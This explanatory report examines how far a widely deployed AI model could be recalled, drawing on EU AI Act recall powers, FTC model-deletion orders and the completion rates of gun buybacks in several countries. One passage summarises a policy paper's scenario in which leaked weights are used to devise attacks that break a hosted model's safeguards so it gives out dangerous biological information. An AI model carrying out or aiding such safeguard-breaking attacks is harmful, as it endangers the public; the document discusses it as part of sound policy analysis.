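# How much of a widely deployed AI system could be recalled or withdrawn

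## What recalling an AI system means and who can order it

Recalling an AI system means taking it back from people who already use it, or making it stop working for them. Car makers, toy makers and governments have long recalled physical goods, with very uneven results, but AI developers have little experience of recalls. AI models now run inside office software, phones, hospitals and government departments, and one could turn out to be dangerous after release. The practical questions would then be how much of it the maker or a government could take back, how quickly, and what would remain in use.

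How much of an AI system can be recalled depends on where copies of the model are stored. If a model exists only on its maker's computers, the maker can end all use with one decision. If copies are on many hard drives whose owners can't be identified, the maker can do little more than publicly ask people to stop using them. Many models fall between these cases, and a popular one is often available through several routes at once.

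Testing before release does not remove the problem. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives two reasons. Testers can miss a hazard, such as one that appears only when a model interacts with other systems or meets a determined attacker. A model can also become more capable after release, because users find better ways to prompt it, connect it to outside tools or build agents on top of it. The second possibility is harder to handle with a recall, because the danger arises after copies of the model have spread.

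### Four ways a model reaches its users

Recalling an AI system requires getting hold of the model's weights. In *The Deletion Remedy*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) describes these as numbers attached to the connections between a network's simulated neurons. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce the model's errors, and together they determine its output for any input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, and training one can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But the trained weights are a file that can be copied at little cost, and anyone who obtains it can largely reproduce the model's abilities without repeating the training.

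Many people use a model *hosted by its maker*. They type into a website or app, or their software connects through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and the maker's computers send back an answer. The weights stay on machines that the maker owns or rents, and users have only an account.

A model can also be *hosted by a cloud company*. Many businesses buy access through the cloud provider that already runs the rest of their software. The customer still holds no weights, but the working copy runs in the cloud company's data centre, and whether the maker can switch it off alone depends on how the two companies have arranged access. O'Brien and colleagues urge developers to take particular care where partners have access to model weights.

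Other models are *installed on a customer's own machines or devices*. A bank or ministry that will not send its data to an outside company may run a copy on its own servers, and a manufacturer may put a small model into every phone or car it sells. The customer then has the model file. The maker usually knows who bought it and may have kept some remote control over it, such as through automatic updates or a licence that needs periodic renewal, but loses that control if the machine has no internet connection.

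Finally, a maker can *release the weights for download*. Anyone may then keep the file, run it, alter it and pass it on, and nobody has a full list of the people who did.

### Recall, withdrawal and milder measures

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that treats AI largely as a matter of product safety, distinguishes between "withdrawal" and "recall", terms that people often use interchangeably. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines *withdrawal* as any measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. *Recall* applies once deployers have the system, and covers any measure meant to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use.

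When a developer hosts its own model, withdrawing the model also recalls it, because closing access ends both new supply and existing use. When the weights are downloadable, deleting the file from the download page withdraws the model but doesn't recall the copies already downloaded, which keep working.

The legal definition of recall covers only AI systems supplied to "deployers", meaning people or bodies that use a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A copy that a hobbyist runs at home is therefore excluded. The definition also applies to AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications, and not to the models inside them. The Act does not separately define the recall of a model, although it lets the Commission request one.

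Full removal is the most extreme of a range of measures that O'Brien and colleagues call "deployment corrections" and sort into five groups.

| Correction | Examples | What users keep |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Blocking particular people or groups; serving only an approved list | The full model, for everyone still allowed in |
| Limits on frequency | A cap on prompts per hour, or on the number of applications built on the model | The same model, in smaller amounts |
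| Limits on capability | Filtering out malware or viral genome sequences; shortening how much text the model can process at once | A weaker model |
| Limits on use | Barring high-stakes applications; cutting the model off from the web and other tools | The model, for fewer purposes |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market; cutting power to the servers; destroying the model; a ban on redeployment until independent review | Nothing, or an older model |

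A developer can combine these. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company finds that its model is powering a political destabilisation campaign. It restores an hourly limit on prompts for everybody except pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. A targeted measure does less damage to innocent users than a shutdown, so a company is more likely to use it early. It works only if the company has already made the approved list and its contracts permit the restriction, both of which the authors recommend.

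In their other scenario, which is more instructive about recalls, the weights of one company's model leak. People use the leaked model to devise attacks that break through the safeguards on a second company's hosted model, which begins to give out dangerous biological information. The second company considers keeping its model available to trusted customers, but attackers could hijack their accounts, so it shuts the model down completely. Later it repairs its defences, partly by training them against the leaked model, and restores service. Nobody recalls the leaked model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections need a developer or another upstream party that controls access, and they regard such restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for openly released models.

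Car recalls usually end in a repair, and AI has rough equivalents. LaLonde's *Explaining model disgorgement*, written for an association of privacy professionals, distinguishes destroying a model from removing the effects of particular training data. Retraining without the offending data is the dependable method, but it is expensive, and the new model may behave too differently to work in products built around the old one. "Unlearning" techniques try to bring the data's influence close to zero without retraining from scratch, and LaLonde describes them as a novel area of research. How much a repair achieves again depends on who holds the copy. A maker that hosts its model can replace the faulty version for every user at once. If the model is downloadable, the old version remains available alongside the repaired one, and users choose between them.

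### Measuring how much came back

The usual measure of a recall is its *completion rate*, the share of affected items that have been returned, repaired, disabled or otherwise accounted for. This rate is the product of two other shares.

completion rate = reach × compliance

*Reach* is the share of affected items that the recalling body can disable directly or whose holders it can identify and contact. *Compliance* is the share of those items that holders then give up, repair or switch off. If reach is 90% and compliance is 60%, the recall is complete for 54% of affected items.

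Reach and compliance are worth separating because different measures raise them. Customer registers and good address data raise reach, while payment, convenience and the threat of a penalty raise compliance. Payment can't raise completion above the limit set by reach. A recall that reaches 30% of items completes at most 30%, even if every person contacted complies. A maker that can disable every copy itself has full reach and hardly needs anyone's cooperation. Cloud hosting is an intermediate case because compliance depends on a handful of companies rather than thousands of owners, so each company's decision tends to affect a large share of use. If one cloud company carried 40% of a model's use and refused to act, that 40% would remain.

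The weak point of the completion rate is its denominator, the number of affected items that existed when the recall began. If owners return 200,000 items, the rate is 80% if 250,000 existed, but only 20% if a million did. Where no register exists, both figures may be honest estimates. Sales records help, but they include items that have since broken or been thrown away. Nobody will ever return those, so counting them lowers the completion rate even though they no longer endanger anyone.

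Another difficulty with recalling AI is deciding what to count. Suppose the maker of an open-weight model handles 95% of all requests on its own servers, and 10,000 downloaded copies handle the rest. Shutting down the servers would remove 95% of the use but none of the downloaded copies. Which figure matters depends on the danger. If the model gives bad medical advice, harm grows with the number of conversations, so a 95% cut is a very good result. If the model can help one determined person build a weapon, the same cut may achieve little, because a single remaining copy could be enough.

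### Powers to order a recall in the European Union

The AI Act contains several recall powers, which differ in whom they address and when they begin to apply. The most direct duty falls on the makers, or "providers", of "high-risk" systems. These are either AI used in sensitive settings that the Act lists, such as biometric identification and the administration of justice, or AI that serves as a safety component in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Under *Article 20*, in the European Commission's edition, a provider with reason to think that such a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the deployers who run the system, but the article does not itself order deployers to stop using it. *Article 24* requires distributors to withdraw or recall a non-conforming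 system they have supplied, or to make sure that someone else in the supply chain does.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed settings and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also largely exempts systems already on the market before those dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type of system, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may go on selling identical ones. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption leaves a serious gap for recalls, because the systems with the most users when the rules take effect will often be exempt.

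National regulators have a broader power, which has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. *Article 79*, in the European Commission's edition, covers any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, evaluates the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it must require the "relevant operator" to fix, withdraw or recall the system within a period it sets, at most 15 working days. If the operator does not do enough, the authority takes its own provisional measures, which can include a recall. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the breach concerns a practice the Act bans.

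The Act's definition of "operator" includes providers, importers, distributors and deployers, so an authority can direct an order at a business that runs its own copy, but not at a hobbyist running one at home. Article 79 also requires the authority to find that the system violates the Act, not just that it is dangerous, before ordering a recall. Most of the detailed requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so at the end of 2026 there are few grounds for a recall, mainly violations of the outright bans and some transparency rules.

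The July 2026 regulation moves supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. It applies to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot, with exceptions for some fields, including law enforcement and finance. The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, can decide to withdraw or recall a system from a national market, and can enforce its decisions with daily penalty payments. It has exclusive authority over the provider, and over deployers only when they belong to the same corporate group. National regulators still supervise unrelated businesses that use the system. Recalling one widely used product from both makers and users could therefore require action by the AI Office and as many as 27 national authorities.

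*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, covers general-purpose models themselves rather than the products built on them. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may request that a provider restrict the supply of its model, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, and if the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This power also takes effect in August 2026. It applies only to providers, but the Act counts a company as a provider even if it gives its model away, so the Commission could send such a request to a publisher of free weights. The publisher could take down the download page but could not withdraw or recall copies already downloaded, and the people who hold those copies would not have received a request.

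One of the EU's July 2026 changes bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026. Under the recital that explains the ban, providers should take corrective measures when users get round a system's safeguards, but only measures that are reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, for example as an open-source release. Providers that keep effective control, for instance through a web interface, can also monitor and report misuse. A company that has given up control of its model may therefore have a lighter duty to correct it.

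### Model deletion in the United States

The nearest American equivalent grew out of privacy law. Since 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models trained on data obtained or kept unlawfully. Wilf-Townsend traces the practice to the case of Cambridge Analytica, which harvested Facebook users' personal information to target advertisements. The FTC's order covered the data and "any algorithms or equations" that originated from it, in whole or in part. Similar orders followed against Everalbum, which had trained face recognition on its users' stored photographs, and the company formerly called Weight Watchers, over a children's weight-loss app. Later orders named the camera maker Ring, the education company Edmodo, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and several data brokers, the last of them in January 2025. Ring's order excused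 deletions that were technically infeasible.

These orders establish that an American agency can make a company destroy a working model. They are weaker as a precedent for a safety recall because they depend on the origin of the training data rather than the danger of the model, so a dangerous model trained on lawful data would not qualify. The FTC has also been inconsistent. When it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings, it restricted future use of the recordings but let Amazon keep the models it had already trained.

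As of 2025, Wilf-Townsend reports, no court had ruled on the remedy and no statute dealt with it specifically. Wilf-Townsend objects that the standard wording would apply the remedy to a model if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed, and proposes that courts weigh the company's culpability, the availability of milder remedies and the hardship to third parties. Hardship to third parties could decide the case for a model that millions of people use, though it hardly matters for a small face-recognition tool. A court could face the question at that larger scale, since The New York Times, in its copyright suit against OpenAI, asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles.

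In the orders that Wilf-Townsend describes, the company that the FTC accused has to delete, but in a more recent case a company that was not accused also deleted data. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that in 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave user photographs to Clarifai, an AI company, which trained facial-recognition models on them. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 and did not accuse Clarifai. In April, Clarifai nonetheless certified to the agency that it had deleted the 3 million photographs, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted, so it is impossible to judge how complete the deletion was. It also did not say how long the models had been in use. Clarifai said it had not shared the photographs with third parties,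 but that assurance did not cover the models.

The FTC now seems less willing to use the remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying in March that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Three months earlier the agency had set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool drafted product reviews. The legal blog Alston Privacy reports that the agency found the original complaint legally insufficient and the order an undue burden on AI innovation. The US government still intervenes against AI models already in use, however. In June 2026 an order to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

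## How many banned guns buybacks have collected

Governments have rarely recalled an AI model, but several have tried to collect guns from the public. Usually, after a mass shooting, the government bans a class of firearm that people had bought lawfully, then runs a buyback that pays owners to hand theirs in. Officials can't disable the guns remotely, so they need each owner to cooperate, as they would with copies of an AI model on people's own hard drives.

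Ministers usually announce how many guns a buyback collected. Calculating what share of the banned guns that represents requires knowing how many people owned in the first place, and in most of these schemes nobody knew.

### New Zealand's count and its four denominators

Attacks on two mosques in Christchurch killed 51 people on 15 March 2019. Within four weeks New Zealand's parliament had banned most semi-automatic guns, and police ran a buyback from 20 June to 20 December. Owners could take their guns to 605 collection events, 43 gun shops or a police station. The Office of the Auditor-General, the country's public auditor, followed the scheme as it ran. Its report, *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), gives a total of 61,332 guns by 13 February 2020. Police had destroyed most of these, and approved gunsmiths had altered the rest to make them legal. Owners had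 also made 1,750 applications to keep using banned guns for particular purposes.

The total barely changed afterwards. The Firearms Safety Authority's *Estimation of civilian held firearms in New Zealand* (2025) gives 61,441 guns collected and destroyed between 2019 and 2021, though this figure may exclude altered guns.

The number of banned guns that existed is much less certain than the number collected. New Zealand licensed gun owners but kept no record of most of their guns, so the police started from an estimate of all the guns in the country, about 1.15 million, and assumed that the ban covered a certain share of each type. Their low estimate counted 5% of 758,811 rifles, 1% of 379,405 shotguns and all 13,175 of the military-style semi-automatics then on record.

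37,941 + 3,794 + 13,175 = 54,910

Assuming higher shares, with 20% of rifles and 2% of shotguns banned, gave an estimate of 172,525 guns. Two weeks later the police used a cruder method, assuming that 5% to 20% of roughly 1.2 million guns were banned, which gave 60,000 to 240,000. The completion rate depends almost entirely on which of the four estimates is used.

| Police estimate of banned guns | Number | 61,332 as a share of it |
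|---|---|---|
| Low, 20 March 2019 | 54,910 | 112% |
| Low, 2 April 2019 | 60,000 | 102% |
| High, 20 March 2019 | 172,525 | 36% |
| High, 2 April 2019 | 240,000 | 26% |

A collection rate of 112% is impossible, so the buyback showed that the two low estimates were wrong, but it did not rule out the high ones. The police asked the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research how reliable the figures were. The institute had medium confidence in the total number of guns and low confidence in the share that the ban covered, partly because customs categories for imports did not match the legal definition. Owners could also turn a legal gun into a banned one, or the reverse, by changing a part. The institute thought that even a significant investment in better data would leave confidence low.

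Compensation spending is also a poor guide to how many of the banned guns were collected. The police expected to spend about NZ$120 million of a NZ$150 million budget, but the underspend could mean that they collected fewer guns than planned or that the guns were cheaper than expected.

### The guns that New Zealand had on record

The police did have a list of one group of guns, military-style semi-automatics. Owning one had required a special licence endorsement, and the police recorded each gun held under it. In December 2019 the list had 15,037 guns on it. By 20 February 2020 owners had handed in 10,009 of them, and another 4,211 were going through some official process.

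10,009 ÷ 15,037 = 67%

(10,009 + 4,211) ÷ 15,037 = 95%

The police could account for 95% of the guns, but had collected a good deal less than that. The 4,211 included dealers' stock awaiting compensation, unusual guns awaiting valuation, and guns whose owners had applied to keep them. Those applicants still had their guns at home, and had to keep them locked up and unused until the police decided. Some of the last 817 were probably harmless. Gunsmiths were due to alter some, others were no longer illegal because their owners had given up a large magazine, and a few may have been errors in the list.

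Even the list was unreliable. The police had earlier put the number of these guns at 13,175, but 14,220 were collected or in process, so the earlier figure was at least 7% too low. A 1973 check of an older register found errors in 66% of its entries, and the authorities later decided that a paper register cost more than it was worth.

The completion rates of 95% for recorded guns and 26% for all guns don't establish that registration made the difference, because the rate for unrecorded guns is too uncertain. Subtracting the recorded guns from the total leaves about 51,000 unrecorded ones that owners had handed in or had altered. The police estimated that the country had started with between 42,000 and 225,000 unrecorded banned guns, so the completion rate for them was somewhere between 23% and 100%. If it was near 23%, recorded guns came back at a much higher rate, but if it was near 100%,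 the record made no difference to how many came back.

Even if the true figure was low, registration might not be the cause, because owners of military-style guns differed in other ways. They had gone through an extra round of licensing, and the police telephoned them directly during the buyback. Besides helping the police reach owners, registration may also make owners more likely to comply, because they know the police have the gun on a list and may fear a visit. New Zealand's figures can't separate these explanations.

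The list did let the police know how many recorded guns were missing, so they could follow up 817 of them one by one. For the unrecorded kind, they could not tell whether almost none or about 174,000 were still out there. A company that has sold copies of a model to 200 businesses could likewise follow up each copy, provided it kept its customer records. A company that has put weights on a public website has at best a count of downloads, so it could not tell how many copies remain.

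### Guns declared and guns collected in Canada

Canada has moved much more slowly. It banned about 1,500 models of "assault-style" firearm in May 2020, including the AR-15 rifle, and further bans in December 2024 and March 2025 brought the total above 2,500. A nationwide buyback for individual owners did not open until 19 January 2026, and owners had ten weeks to sign up. A six-week trial the previous autumn, in an area chosen for its small number of gun owners, had collected 25 guns. The Government of Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program Pilot* attributes some of the trial's difficulties to a short sign-up period and a confusing website.

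Declaring a gun, online or by post, was only the first step toward handing it over. Officials then assessed the declaration and the owner booked an appointment, at which the police or a mobile unit took the gun, checked it and sent it for destruction. When declarations closed on 31 March, 37,869 owners had declared more than 67,000 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). Late files brought the number of declared guns above 68,000.

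In June the government announced a much bigger number, over 142,000 guns "declared, collected, or destroyed". The Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) breaks down the total. Individuals had declared more than 68,000 guns, and businesses had claimed for more than 61,900 in the second phase of their own scheme. The only guns that had certainly been collected and destroyed were the roughly 12,000 from an earlier business phase.

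The government promised final collection figures after the programme, which ended in October 2026. A month later, the gun-control group PolySeSouvient complained that the government still had not disclosed how many guns it had recovered. In its scorecard on the government's promises, *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026), the group also points out that declaring a gun is not the same as handing it in.

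Payments offer a rough substitute for a count of the guns collected. *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*, from Rebel News, a partisan outlet hostile to the government, cites a federal spending record that lists C$58.4 million for individuals at the end of September. The government had set aside C$248.6 million for about 136,000 guns, or roughly C$1,830 each. At that average, C$58.4 million would have paid for about 32,000 guns, a little under half of those declared. The real average may have been quite different, and payments for guns collected late would not yet have appeared, so this estimate indicates only the rough scale.

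Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026), published in early October, doesn't settle how many guns were collected either. The 41% would be about 56,000 guns if it is a share of the 136,000 budgeted for, but 28,000 if it is a share of those declared.

### Why 136,000 is not the number of banned guns in Canada

News reports generally compared the 68,000 declared guns with the figure of 136,000 and concluded that about half had been declared. CP24's *federal gun buyback program will likely miss mark* (2026) explains that 136,000 is the number of guns the C$248.6 million budget could pay for, so the 50% is a share of what the budget could cover. The Government of Canada (2026) told owners at the launch that it would handle declarations mainly in order of arrival, as funds allowed, which suggests the money might not cover every eligible gun.

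The minister in charge has nonetheless defended 136,000 as an estimate of how many eligible guns there are. CFJC Today's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026) reports that a gun owners' association put the number much higher, and that the minister blamed the gun lobby for misinformation.

No one could have counted the guns Canada banned in 2020, because owners did not have to register many of the rifles. *Cost Estimate of the Firearm Buy-Back Program* (Giswold and Stanton, 2021), a Parliamentary Budget Office report, gives a government estimate of about 150,000 guns and an industry estimate of about 518,000. The two sides largely agreed on the number of registered guns, of which the national police had 108,047 on file, but disagreed on the number of unregistered ones.

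Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025) explain that officials estimated the number of unregistered guns by taking open-source records from 2012 and adding 25% for market growth, which gave about 40,000. The industry association surveyed importers about their current and past permits and got roughly ten times as many. Giswold and Stanton could not fully reconcile the two estimates. An import survey could easily overcount, since some of the imported guns will have been exported again, scrapped or lost.

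There is one piece of evidence that the government's method undercounted. Its estimate of 150,000 guns included about 9,000 held by businesses. The Government of Canada's *Progress update of the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* records that businesses claimed for 12,195 guns in the first business phase, which covered only the 2020 models. That is a third more than the government had estimated, even without counting any business that did not claim. This is a reason to doubt the total of 150,000, though it doesn't show that the industry was right about private owners.

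The 68,000 guns that individuals declared are 13% of the stock if the industry's estimate of 518,000 was right, or 45% if the government's estimate of 150,000 was. Both rates are too high, because people could also declare models banned in 2024 and 2025, which neither estimate includes.

Businesses claimed compensation for about 74,000 guns over the two phases, more than all individual owners declared, though officials had thought in 2024 that businesses held 6% of the stock. This is probably because dealers can't sell banned guns, which take up space and tie up money, and compensation is often the easiest way to get some of the money back. The result is encouraging for recalls from distributors, but less so for recalls from a bank that has built its customer service around a purchased AI model, because the bank wants to keep using it.

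### Provincial refusals and four amnesty extensions

CFJC Today's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026) lists Alberta, Saskatchewan, Manitoba, Ontario, and Newfoundland and Labrador among the Canadian provinces that rejected the plan, while Quebec supported it. Alberta and Saskatchewan also passed laws that kept the programme from operating there. Residents still declared 7,334 guns in Alberta and 1,255 in Saskatchewan, together about 13% of all the guns that individuals declared. PolySeSouvient reports that these guns remained uncollected.

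The loss was probably larger than that, because owners in those two provinces also declared less. The table compares each province's share of the registered guns that the 2020 ban covered (from Giswold and Stanton) with its share of the guns declared in 2026 (calculated from the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory*, 2026).

| Province | Share of registered banned guns | Share of declared guns |
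|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 41% | 41% |
| Alberta | 20% | 11% |
| British Columbia | 18% | 23% |
| Quebec | 8% | 14% |
| Saskatchewan | 4% | 2% |
| Manitoba | 3% | 4% |

Owners in Alberta and Saskatchewan declared about half as many guns as their provinces' share of the register would predict. Ontario's government also rejected the plan, but owners there declared guns in exact proportion to its share. A provincial government's opposition may therefore matter less than a law that stops collection, since owners have little reason to declare a gun that nobody can collect. The comparison is loose because it leaves out rifles that owners never had to register, which may be spread differently across the country. Political attitudes to guns also vary by province, regardless of the law.

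Meanwhile the government repeatedly extended the deadline for getting rid of a banned gun. The 2020 ban came with an amnesty, during which owners could keep their guns without facing prosecution. It was due to end on 30 April 2022, but the government extended it to October 2023, then October 2025, then October 2026. In June 2026 it dropped the fixed date because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a challenge to the ban. The amnesty now ends 90 days after the court rules, probably in 2027. PolySeSouvient counts this as the fourth extension.

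As a result, an owner who has kept a banned gun since 2020 has so far broken no law by doing so, and the buyback has closed before owners have to comply. Some of those owners will comply later without payment, by having the gun deactivated, exporting it or giving it to the police. Others may already have done so, and the declaration figures don't include them. Canada's final completion rate can't be known for at least another year, and it may never be known precisely, because the number of unregistered rifles could be 40,000 or 400,000.

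### Australia in 1996 and in 2026

Australia ran the best-known buyback, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania in 1996. It collected about 650,000 guns in 1996 and 1997, ten times New Zealand's total. Researchers commonly estimate that this was about a fifth of all the guns in Australia, but the ban covered only certain types, chiefly semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and pump-action shotguns. The share of banned guns collected is uncertain because several states had never registered those types, and estimates of how many had existed varied widely.

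A second national buyback is now under way, following the December 2025 attack on a Hanukkah festival at Bondi Beach that killed 15 people. It works differently in New South Wales, the largest state taking part, which has capped the number of guns a person may own at four, or ten for farmers and sporting shooters, and is buying back the surplus. Because the state registers individual guns, it can work out who is over the limit, and its firearms registry began contacting eligible owners in late October. *Buyback bookings* (2026), by the Australian news agency AAP, reports that up to 274,000 of more than a million guns could be handed in.

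Collection began on 2 November. In the first month owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in 8,946 more, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The surrendered guns are 0.7% of the possible 274,000, or 4% with the applications included. These figures are weak evidence of how many guns the scheme will collect, because only six police stations accepted guns in November and another 34 were due to start in December. Owners of expensive guns also have a reason to wait, because a second phase with much higher payments begins in early 2027.

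Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, the small district around Canberra, have joined the national scheme. Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory have declined. The Australian Capital Territory adds little because it has only 23,000 guns in all, a figure the prime minister gave in CNA's *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026).

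Western Australia had already run six voluntary buybacks of its own between February 2024 and January 2026. The Government of Western Australia's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered* reports that owners and dealers handed in 83,764 guns, and that gun ownership fell by 24% in two years. If the surrendered guns account for that whole fall, the state began with about 350,000. This is a good result for a voluntary scheme, but it took nearly two years, and the payments accompanied strict new gun laws.

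The number of guns left after a buyback also depends on new sales. In New South Wales, dealers' sales dropped from around 5,000 guns a month to 2,000 after the new laws passed, and the total number of guns began to fall for the first time in decades, before the buyback started. These figures come from The Point's *The gun buyback can work, NSW shows us how*, published by the Australia Institute, a think tank that supports the scheme. If sales had continued at 5,000 a month, new guns would have replaced all 274,000 surplus ones in under five years.

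### American bans without payment

When the United States has banned or restricted guns and accessories without paying owners, visible compliance has been very low. In 2019, for example, the federal government banned bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, and required owners to destroy them or hand them in. The federal firearms agency estimated that Americans had between 280,000 and 520,000 of them, but it received only several hundred in the first weeks. Actual compliance was certainly higher than those figures imply, because owners could legally destroy bump stocks at home without reporting it, and nobody has counted how many did. The Supreme Court overturned the ban in 2024, which left owners who had kept their bump stocks better off than those who had complied.

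New York State's SAFE Act of 2013 required less of gun owners. It banned sales of what it defined as assault weapons but let existing owners keep theirs if they registered them. State police figures released in 2015 showed about 45,000 registered. Gun-industry groups had estimated that there were around a million in the state, which would make the registration rate under 5%. Those groups opposed the law and their estimate could easily be too high, but even if the true number were a tenth of it, the rate would be 45%.

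American cities and states also hold voluntary buybacks, which offer anyone a reward for handing in a gun but don't accompany a ban. An event in Rochester in October 2026 collected more than 600 guns, and Fanelli (2026), in *AG James touts 10,000 guns collected in buybacks. Do they prevent crime?*, reports that the New York attorney general's buybacks have now collected 10,000. These buybacks don't aim to collect a particular set of guns, so there is no total from which to calculate the share collected. They can only be judged by whether they reduce violence, which Fanelli reports is still in question.

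### Whether the dangerous guns came back

A completion rate counts every gun equally, but the people most likely to misuse a gun may also be the least likely to give it up. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 guns are banned, and ten of them belong to people who will use them to hurt someone. If those people hand in one of the ten and other owners hand in 70% of theirs, the buyback collects 694 guns. That is a completion rate of 69%, but nine of the ten guns that will be used to hurt someone are still in their owners' hands.

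Nobody has measured those two rates separately in a real buyback, but New Zealand's records show who took part. Only people with a valid firearms licence could claim payment. Others could hand in guns under an amnesty, without payment or prosecution, and those guns made up 8.7% of the total. So at least nine in ten of the guns came from people who had already passed the police's checks. Assessors rated 58% of the guns as new or nearly new and only 2% as poor. The Auditor-General declined to judge whether the country had become safer and recommended that the police find out.

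Guns held by licensed owners can still pose a risk. One of the two Bondi attackers legally owned six guns. The new cap would have required him to give up at most two, or none if he had counted as a sporting shooter. A cap also lets owners choose which guns to surrender, and most will presumably give up the ones they use least.

Canadian police data also suggest that reducing the domestic stock of guns could reduce the supply to criminals, for example through fewer thefts and illegal sales. *Most crime guns traced by RCMP came from within Canada* (Bronskill, 2026) draws on internal reports from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force, on guns recovered in 2023 and 2024. Of the guns that the force could trace to a source, the vast majority came from within the country, including nearly all the rifles and shotguns. But the figures leave out guns that the police could not trace,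 and the guns from within Canada were not necessarily of a banned type or owned by people who would have sold them to the government.

What a buyback bans can matter more than the share of banned guns it collects. Canada's list of more than 2,500 banned models leaves out the SKS, a cheap semi-automatic rifle popular with hunters, including in Indigenous communities. Even if every owner of a banned gun had complied, all of those rifles would still be in circulation. PolySeSouvient says the SKS is the model most often used in the country's recent mass shootings and killings of police officers. The government put the SKS under review in December 2025, but almost a year later the advisory group had not met.

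## How amnesty terms and payment change what is handed in

Besides choosing which guns an amnesty or buyback covers, a government has to decide how long the scheme lasts, whether people must give their names, what to pay them, where they can take their guns, whether they may lawfully keep some of them, and what happens to anyone who misses the deadline. Governments have not tested these terms one at a time, so most of the evidence comes from comparing schemes that also differed in other ways.

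New Zealand's 2019 scheme is the best documented. Owners of newly banned guns had four ways to comply, listed here with provisional figures from the Office of the Auditor-General.

| Option | Terms | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender for payment | Valid gun licence; price set by model and condition | Most guns |
| Surrender under amnesty alone | No licence needed; no payment and no prosecution | 8.7% of guns collected |
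| Permanent alteration to make the gun legal | Approved gunsmith; subsidy of up to NZ$300 | 2,717 guns by 21 December 2019 |
| Permit to keep the gun | NZ$204 fee; for pest control, collections, museums, theatre and dealers | 1,750 applications, of which police had approved 611 and refused 117 by February 2020 |

The 8.7% is about 5,000 guns. Many of their holders probably had no licence and couldn't have claimed the money, so the figure doesn't show that licensed owners would also have given up their guns without payment.

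### Prices by condition and flat prices

New Zealand's police set a base price for each make and model, and paid 95% of it for a new or nearly new gun, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition. These prices may help explain why so few of the guns collected were in poor condition, although licensed enthusiasts probably look after their guns anyway.

Pricing by model took a lot of work. The list grew from 314 guns in the first version to 454 in the last. The police raised 273 payments after people had handed items in. The accounting firm KPMG, which drew up the list, also had to consider that owners might take a gun apart and claim for the pieces, which were sometimes worth more than the whole.

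Few owners acted before they knew the prices. By 18 June 2019, two days before the price list came out, they had handed in 672 guns and declared another 4,815 online, according to a government statement in Scoop's *Firearms buy-back scheme strikes fair balance*. They later handed in or altered about 60,000 more. Payment may well explain the increase, but the collection events also hadn't started by 18 June, and owners who knew that money was coming had good reason to wait for it.

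A flat price is simpler to run, but it attracts cheap guns rather than valuable ones. If a government pays A$1,000 for any rifle, the owner of a rifle worth A$300 gains A$700 by surrendering it, while the owner of one worth A$2,000 loses A$1,000. New South Wales has this problem in its current buyback. The NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW* lists fixed payments of A$1,000 for a centrefire rifle, A$600 for a rimfire rifle and A$450 for an air rifle. From early 2027 owners can pay for a valuation instead, but only for guns worth at least A$3,000. Dalton, in *PAY PEOPLE WHAT THE GUN IS ACTUALLY WORTH*, complains that a A$2,000 rifle is worth too much for the fixed payment and too little for a valuation. Dalton is a state politician who voted against the law, but the government's own terms confirm the gap.

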